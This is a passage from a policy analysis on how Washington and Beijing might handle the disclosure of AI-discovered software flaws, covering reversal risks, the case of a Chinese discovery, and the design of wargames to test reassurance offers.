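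Silence would also be weak evidence of hostility. Chinese ministries may disagree about who should answer, or fear that naming a technical contact would give American intelligence a target. Washington could repeat the invitation once, in private, and meanwhile withhold the test results. If Chinese hackers used one of the flaws against an American hospital that had not yet installed the fix, Washington should also end the advance warnings, but it could continue to publish fixes for everyone.

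### If Washington reverses the offer

American politics could undo the arrangement even if Beijing cooperated. A congressional committee might accuse the laboratory of helping China, or another department might announce new chip controls the day before the review. A paper on the website of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of an "AI race" makes cooperation politically difficult because leaders who cooperate appear to be conceding an advantage. It recommends building trust gradually through practical cooperation instead of seeking sweeping agreements.

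Washington can reduce the damage by giving early what it cannot take back, such as the fixes. A promise of future test results is much easier to cancel, so the White House should make it only for the period up to the review and only after the departments that could obstruct it have agreed. It should also tell key members of Congress before day 33. If it already expects to announce chip controls during those four months, it should warn Beijing at the start that the two policies will run at the same time. Beijing would dislike the controls just as much but would have less reason to think the offer was a trick.

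### If a Chinese laboratory made the discovery

The same sequence would have different effects if China went first. Most Americans assume that China is behind, so the news would make the gap look smaller, as DeepSeek's R1 did. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous when small leads decide it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that a country that is behind will hold back from using a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. An American official who accepted that reasoning might see the announcement as a sign that China was about to stop holding back.

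Beijing would also find it harder to split the message between a company and the government. Officials in Washington would probably assume the company had the Communist Party's permission to speak, so a technical notice from it would seem less independent than one from an American company. It might be better for the Chinese government to speak first and name the company's engineers as contacts. American companies would distrust Chinese fixes at least as much as Chinese companies would distrust American ones, which is another reason to send descriptions of the flaws and let the developers write the fixes themselves.

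The best offer China could add would be to disclose flaws that its own hackers were already using. If the list included some that American investigators had found in attacks on power or water companies, the investigators would recognise them and could see that Beijing was giving up something of value. Disclosing these would be stronger evidence of restraint than disclosing flaws nobody had yet exploited. Beijing might hesitate because the list would amount to an admission, so Washington could agree in advance not to ask how the laboratory had found each flaw.

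Beijing might ask for looser chip controls in return. Washington would be unlikely to agree, since many Americans would see the discovery as a sign that the controls were too weak. Beijing would have a better chance if it asked for the same advance warnings that American companies receive. China's leaders face no national election that could overturn the arrangement, but they could end it without public debate, and American officials would have little warning.

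### What simulations have tested

Governments could rehearse such a sequence before they needed it. RAND researchers have developed a game, Breakwater, about the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) describes the game as a way to examine when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These can suggest what to study, but they do not test whether offering reassurance changes what players do.

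Two other RAND publications describe related exercises. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) covers a game about how national leaders would handle the arrival of AGI amid economic, military and cultural problems. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a sudden crisis. These exercises are useful for finding gaps in American plans but less suited to predicting Beijing's response, because their purpose is to prepare the United States.

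The closest design is in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes crisis games from early 2023. The games varied what players knew about a rival's AI, which is what a disclosure changes. But the games took place three years before Mythos, so the players had to imagine AI that could threaten whole industries.

A game about paired disclosures would need at least four versions, in which the players representing Beijing received no message, the disclosure alone, the fixes alone, or both together. Comparing them would separate the effect of offering the fixes from the effect of the disclosure, which no historical case can do. If the offer reduced the share of teams that chose to race from 60 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 95 games of each version, or 380 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Many of the players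 would have to know how Chinese officials make decisions.
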